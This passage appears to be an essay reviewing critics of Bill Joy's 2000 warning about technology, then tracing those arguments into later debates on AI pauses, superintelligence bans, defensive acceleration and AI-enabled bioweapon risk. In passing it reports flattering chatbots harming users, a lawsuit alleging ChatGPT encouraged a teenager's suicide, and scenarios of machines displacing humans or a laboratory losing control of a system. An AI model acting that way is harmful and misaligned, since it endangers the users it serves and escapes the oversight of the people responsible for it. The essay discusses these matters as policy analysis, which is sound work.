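Max More was a philosopher and the president of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that favoured using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He published his reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), on 7 May 2000. He complained that Joy had ignored years of work on these dangers, including the Foresight Institute's, and he called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. A press release on 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), listed Kurzweil among his allies.

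Joy had hoped that people could agree "as a species" on where they were going. More answered that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and relatively easy to detect. He thought that adding coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. These objections are strong against a worldwide ban on GNR but weaker against a short list of forbidden projects. More himself saw a place for voluntarily giving up dangerous methods where safer ones exist.

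He doubted that such restraint would be enough, because reckless or hostile developers would refuse even fine-grained limits. He argued that open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster to have the best defences, writing that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament." He wanted more work on defending against nanotechnology, deactivating engineered pathogens and limiting runaway artificial intelligence.

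Other people's refusal to stop justifies faster research by careful people only if that research helps defenders more than attackers and the attackers cannot copy the results. Joy's central fear was that they could, since designs would circulate as information. More did not address this. He also called genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, without giving a reason, although Kurzweil and Joy both considered engineered pathogens the nearest threat.

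The ethical objection to relinquishment starts from the harm it would cause. More compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment looks equally attractive if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the risk of extinction. More thought it would almost certainly fail, and that in the meantime billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies could cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people had learned to excuse.

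Anyone who proposes a ban should have to account for these losses. But the losses depend on how much Joy wanted to ban, and a narrow ban would leave most medical research alone. Joy told Walker that people might substantially extend their lives in their existing bodies if they proceeded with extreme caution.

More went further and wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above "mere survival". Evidence about whether relinquishment was feasible or whether defences would work could not settle that disagreement over values. Many people would accept that an explorer may risk death to make a discovery, but More's position would also endanger everyone who had not agreed to the risk.

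### Merging with machines, or giving way to them

More hoped to avoid a contest between people and intelligent machines by merging the two. He borrowed the phrase "embrace and extend" from business strategy and argued that the more quickly and continuously people absorbed advances in computing, the smaller the risk that the technology would run away from them. Joy did not believe the result would still be human. He told Walker that if people created silicon life and let it evolve, "it won't be human for long." Merging would also not solve the problem of malicious individuals. Joy quoted a passage in which Moravec himself described how dangerous a human could be after becoming "an unbounded superintelligent robot".

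Moravec accepted that machines would take over from people. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and called them "children of our minds". His forecast was similar to Joy's, but he denied that the outcome would be a loss.

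Joy wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He told Salon that human evolution had become cultural, and that Moravec wanted to bring back a Darwinian process as a side effect of capitalism, without anybody having asked for it. Moravec's forecast also fits the comparison with children badly. Children do not usually price their parents out of food and land, but in another passage that Joy quoted, Moravec predicted that competition among robot industries would make matter, energy and space too expensive for biological humans to survive. He wrote that taxes and other government measures might support them, perhaps for a long while.

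### Attack and defence

Moravec spoke directly after Joy at Stanford on 1 April 2000. According to organism.earth's transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and every small improvement gives a company an advantage over its rivals. He relied instead on social defences. Instructions for making dynamite are easy to find, yet bombings remain isolated incidents. If somebody released an engineered disease, he argued, a thousand times as many people would work against it as had created it, though he admitted that there might be considerable damage first.

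Joy thought that attackers had an advantage that defenders could not overcome by outnumbering them. He told Salon that a burglar can walk down the street looking for a house with a broken alarm, whereas a householder needs an alarm that works. At Stanford he asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's report in the Integrity Papers, describes Merkle as evading the question. It also describes him urging researchers to develop the technology before people with a different view of the world do. That advice is sound only if developing it first provides a usable defence.

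In an invented example, the total risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent. Careful developers cause 4 percentage points of it, and everyone else causes 6.

- If the careful developers stop and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 6 percent.
- If their absence also removes defences and doubles the remaining risk, it rises to 12 percent.
- If they give up only their most dangerous designs, cutting their own share from 4 points to 1, and continue to work on defences, it falls to 7 percent.

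Stopping makes things worse only if it raises the risk from everyone else by more than two-thirds, from 6 points to above 10. More and Moravec had to assume an increase at least that large. Joy's claim that a defence must be perfect implies a much smaller increase, because careful developers who stop take away little protection if their defences would have failed anyway. Joy also wanted everyone to stop, so a treaty that worked would reduce the 6 points from everyone else as well. None of them estimated any of these quantities.

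Joy's claim is too strong for something that spreads by copying itself. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so a vaccine or quarantine can succeed without preventing every case. But people would have to deploy the defence in time, which is much harder if an attacker releases several different pathogens. An essay in Salon (2003) accepted that individuals would one day trade "the secrets of mass death" but still concluded that the open pursuit of knowledge was the best weapon against this threat. Openness helps defenders find countermeasures quickly, though it also gives attackers the designs.

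### Brown and Duguid among the critics

| | Are the dangers feasible? | Can people steer the technologies? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Yes, within decades | Yes, if they act soon | Relinquishment, inspections and a scientific oath |
| Brown and Duguid | Serious harm is possible; extinction is unlikely in the near term | Yes, through institutions and public pressure | New institutions, early consultation and some delay |
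| Kurzweil | Yes | They can shape designs but not halt whole fields | Fine-grained relinquishment, regulation and technical defences |
| More | Yes for nanotechnology and artificial intelligence | Only piecemeal | Faster development in open societies, and merging with machines |
| Dertouzos | Unknown | Not by prediction alone | Continued research, with guidelines and regulation |
| Moravec | Yes | They cannot stop them | Social defences, and acceptance of machine successors |

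Brown and Duguid doubted the near-term danger more than Kurzweil or More did. In their chapter, they cited a survey of experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. They also thought that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, a judgement that looks much less plausible now.

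Kurzweil and Brown and Duguid all accused other forecasters of linear thinking. Kurzweil meant that forecasters expect too little change because they miss exponential growth, while Brown and Duguid meant that they expect too much because they follow a single trend and ignore the forces working against it. Brown and Duguid added that people rarely predict real bursts of exponential growth, such as the spread of the World Wide Web, and that predicted bursts often fail to happen. This directly challenges Kurzweil's method, but it leaves open the possibility of a dangerous burst that nobody expects.

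Brown and Duguid were closer to Joy than to More on restraint. More wanted open societies to accelerate, but Brown and Duguid wrote that delay and caution "are not necessarily bad, particularly when speed is part of the problem". They valued institutions partly because institutions slow change. A person can therefore think the dangers Joy described are remote and still want more restraint than someone who thinks they are near.

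Brown and Duguid agreed more with Kurzweil on practical measures. Both praised the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Brown and Duguid compared with the National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA research. Both also used the computer virus as an encouraging example, though Kurzweil emphasised the technical immune system and Brown and Duguid emphasised the people around it. The "I love you" virus of 2000 spread because its subject line persuaded people to open it, and the same networks that carried it helped users find cures and investigators trace its source. Brown and Duguid conceded in a footnote that a threat to computer networks does not threaten humanity's existence, which limits how well either version of the example answers Joy.

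## How the same arguments returned in the debate on AI risk

Robotics, in which Joy included artificial intelligence, has caused a larger public dispute since 2000 than either of his other two fields. Some later writers discussed his essay by name, while others made similar proposals without any known influence from him or his critics.

### Stopping

The law professor John McGinnis (2010) answered Joy directly in *Accelerating AI*, arguing that relinquishment would have no effect unless it became law, and that legal prohibitions would fail. If the United States gave up AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. An international ban would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and inspectors would have a harder job. A nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a large plant, but there might be many ways to build a machine with general human abilities,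 and McGinnis thought that researchers could work on them "in a garage".

He called the scientific oath Joy's main idea for carrying out relinquishment, repeating Brown and Duguid's mistake of overlooking the treaties and inspections. But his objections to the oath itself are good. Many scientists would not accept Joy's forecast, and governments and companies would put pressure on those who did. Even a willing scientist could not easily tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous machines. That difficulty also affects any narrow list of forbidden research, including Kurzweil's.

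The remark about the garage is now out of date. By the 2020s companies were training the most capable models on huge clusters of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a small laboratory. But anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, because it is a file, so inspectors would have to act before training finished.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. They gave human cloning as an example of a technology that society had already paused. The letter does not cite Joy. It asked for much less than he did, since it set a single threshold and left the rest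 of AI research alone, but the laboratories still did not pause.

In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement does not cite Joy either, but it comes closer to relinquishment because it has no end date and forbids a goal nobody has yet reached. Joy had also wanted people to agree on where they were going, and he expected them to use that agreement to decide what to give up. The 2025 signatories wanted the ban first and made agreement the condition for lifting it, which puts the burden of proof on developers.

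Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They proposed a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under supervision and forbid publishing research into more powerful AI techniques. The publication ban closely resembles Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The chip controls would probably fail without the ban, because better methods let people achieve the same result with fewer chips.

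Some heads of AI companies later moved in the same direction. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now backed calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

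Amodei made More's argument about unilateral disarmament, though he cited Joy and not More. He wrote that Joy's essay had "a profound impact" on him when it appeared, and he quoted it at length, but he rejected the "broad" relinquishment of whole areas of technology. He proposed that democracies deny their rivals chips and chip-making equipment, then use the lead to develop AI more carefully. He saw no meaningful way to enforce a general halt. But if chips are scarce enough to hold back a rival state, inspectors could also use that scarcity to help enforce a treaty, at least until the state learned to make its own chips, which Amodei expected to take only a few years.

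Amodei also describes a case in which scientists came close to what Joy wanted. In 2024 a group of prominent biologists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Existing enzymes might be unable to digest them, so they could spread unchecked and crowd out other life, much like Joy's gray goo. The biologists thought mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades, and recommended that nobody try to make them. They were proposing fine-grained relinquishment of a single design, well before anyone could build it. Giving up mirror life means forgoing little, however, whereas Amodei estimates that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year.

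### Defence first

More had wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a condition missing from More's argument. He agreed with Joy's critics that nobody could reliably ban a profitable technology that needs no rare materials, and with Joy that a single breach of some bans could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast each technology develops, and therefore which ones arrive first.

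Bostrom's policy, which he called differential technological development, was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons. Research that helped attackers and defenders equally would not improve security, but Bostrom made an exception for such research in countries he considered responsible. This exception brings his position closer to More's. Bostrom also knew the dispute directly, since he discussed Joy's article and the replies to it in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003).

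McGinnis proposed a version for AI. He wanted the American government to fund research into "friendly" AI, which would not use its autonomy to harm people, through peer-reviewed grants like those for medical research. If friendly systems kept a lead in computing power, they could help contain dangerous ones. McGinnis admitted that the government had no clear definition of what it would be paying for. This is a serious weakness, because if reviewers cannot identify safe research, the grants may speed up all AI research. The programmer Vitalik Buterin revived the general idea in 2023 as "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. Amodei has a similar plan to use a lead in chips to gain time for safety work.

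Joy and Kurzweil supported both restriction and defence. American scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which killed about 50 million people, and the government had put its full genome in a public database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" in *A recipe for destruction*, which appeared in the New York Times on 17 October. They argued that no responsible scientist would publish precise plans for an atomic bomb, and that the genome was more dangerous. Making the virus would require no plutonium or enriched uranium, they wrote, and its release could kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a modern city might kill one million.

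Kurzweil and Joy proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full genome only under security assurances. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. The proposals combined Joy's limits on knowledge with Kurzweil's preference for keeping the field open and putting more effort into defence. These aims conflict to some extent, because people developing defences need the sequences. Supporters of publication had argued that the work would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Controlled access is a reasonable compromise, but it came too late for this genome, and Kurzweil and Joy compared withdrawing it to getting horses back into the barn.

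By then Joy had softened his claim that nobody could rely on defences. In 2006 he told Huang that his firm was looking for antivirals, faster diagnosis and new kinds of vaccine, and that these could reduce the risk of a pandemic. He no longer expected human extinction this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". He still wanted scientists to stop publishing the sequences of pathogens, and he thought this would hinder innovation only slightly.

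Amodei also discusses the 1918 virus in his essay. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order fulfilled an order containing the virus's sequence, and he notes that no federal rule required them to screen orders. Two famous technologists had described the danger in a national newspaper about twenty years earlier, yet most suppliers had not taken an obvious precaution. This is poor support for Brown and Duguid's hope that warning about a danger prevents it.

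Amodei also explains why the attacks Joy feared have been rare. Mass killing requires motive and ability, and few people have both, since anyone trained to work with dangerous pathogens usually has a career to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise. A capable AI model could give people with the motive the skill they lack. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Brown and Duguid had written that isolated individuals were hardly a threat to society as a whole, and Amodei's argument is the most specific reason yet to doubt that. He concedes that many people with the motive may lack the patience for months of work, but he considers that very flimsy protection.

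Amodei agrees with Joy that biological attacks are hard to defend against, but he is more hopeful about defending computer networks. He argues that a disease spreads by itself, while a defence requires people to organise detection, vaccination and treatment very quickly, so he expects prevention to be the main protection for now. Anthropic trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons and runs a separate filter to block such answers. The filter accounts for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. A company can save that money by dropping the filter, so Amodei thinks laws may be necessary. The filter restricts access to one kind of knowledge, as the op-ed had proposed for the genome, although Amodei rejects relinquishment as a general policy.

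### What machines could not do

Brown and Duguid were reassured about robots largely because of what machines could not do in 2000. In their short reply, they wrote that robot intelligence was "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way". Without learning, they argued, machines would lack simple common sense for a long time. They noted that Toyota, after investing heavily in robots, was apparently considering putting people back on many production lines. Talking machines followed routes that their designers had chosen to avoid the full complexity of human language. Brown and Duguid therefore thought machines were a long way from having a five-year-old's abilities. They thought software agents would complement people, because the agents were good at sorting data but poor at judgement.

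They also gave a social reason, which was that people learn to speak, reason and judge by living among other people, and robots had no such life. They concluded that artificial life would be a metaphor for society and no threat to it, at least until it could "enter a debate", survive a committee meeting, join a union, pass a law or engineer a cartel. In the longer chapter, Brown and Duguid added that machines would have to do such things "among themselves", which is a harder test. They also cited a rating of zero from experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference. Those experts had some basis for a short-term forecast, but very little for ruling out an event forever.

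The claims about learning and language have proved wrong. Modern language models acquire almost all their abilities by learning from examples, and nobody scripts their conversations in advance. Amodei wrote that within three years AI had gone from struggling with elementary arithmetic to doing almost all the coding for some of the strongest engineers he knew. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues found that the model was more persuasive in debates than humans were when it had basic personal information about its opponents. Developers now build systems in which several AI agents divide a task among themselves.

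Machines have therefore met part of Brown and Duguid's test. It is less clear that they have met its stricter form, because people usually set up the teams of agents and give them their task. Brown and Duguid also listed summoning a constitutional convention. Machines have not done this, but a group of agents could do a lot of damage without it.

Brown and Duguid were wrong partly because they treated decades of slow progress in language as a guide to the future, even though they had pointed out that people rarely predict real bursts of exponential growth. Joy's expectation of intelligent robots by about 2030 was much closer. His reliance on computing power also looks better than it did, because Amodei and his colleagues found that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. This supports Joy on feasibility, but it does not show that anyone can predict the social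 consequences from the same trend.

Brown and Duguid were better at anticipating legal problems. They warned that autonomous software would blur the distinction between an independent actor and somebody's agent, and that people needed to know who would be responsible when it caused harm. Neither man is known to have reconsidered the claims about machine abilities since modern AI arrived, and Joy is not known to have returned to the dispute in that time.

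### Whether society adapts in time

The closest modern counterpart to Brown and Duguid's main argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They reject technological determinism and emphasise slow adoption and the role of institutions. This is very similar to Brown and Duguid's idea of co-evolution, but no link between the two is known. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, while Brown and Duguid put more weight on inventing new institutions.

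Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives two examples of how hard it is to predict social effects from a technology alone. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users, and many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened. Both examples count against determinism. The first is also a problem for anyone who relies on institutions, because institutions can hardly prepare for a harm that nobody expects.

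The 2026 reply *AI is not normal technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it is not evidence against the essay's argument. Scott Alexander and his colleagues had made a stronger objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adopt them.

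Another reason Amodei expects faster change is that AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and so helps build the next generation of AI. That process does not depend on hospitals or banks changing their habits. He accepts that many social consequences may arrive a few years after the technology, so he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more about how long the delay will be than about whether there will be one. Slow adoption gives people time to deal with harms that require widespread use, such as mass unemployment, but it gives much less protection if one laboratory loses control of a system or one attacker uses a system to make a weapon.

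McGinnis had suggested that AI could help institutions keep up by analysing the effects of new technologies quickly enough to warn governments of danger. This would narrow the gap in speed that Joy complained of, but governments would then depend on AI for warnings about AI.

Local resistance to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, fits Brown and Duguid's account well. Opponents in many American towns worry about electricity bills and water. Neighbours with similarly local concerns helped to slow nuclear power. In both cases, people could restrain a technology without agreeing on its worst dangers. But a town that rejects a data centre cannot stop a company from building it elsewhere.

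In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. The case raises the question of responsibility that Brown and Duguid had identified. Like the cost of StarLink, such a suit can make companies more careful, but only after a first failure has happened and society has survived it.
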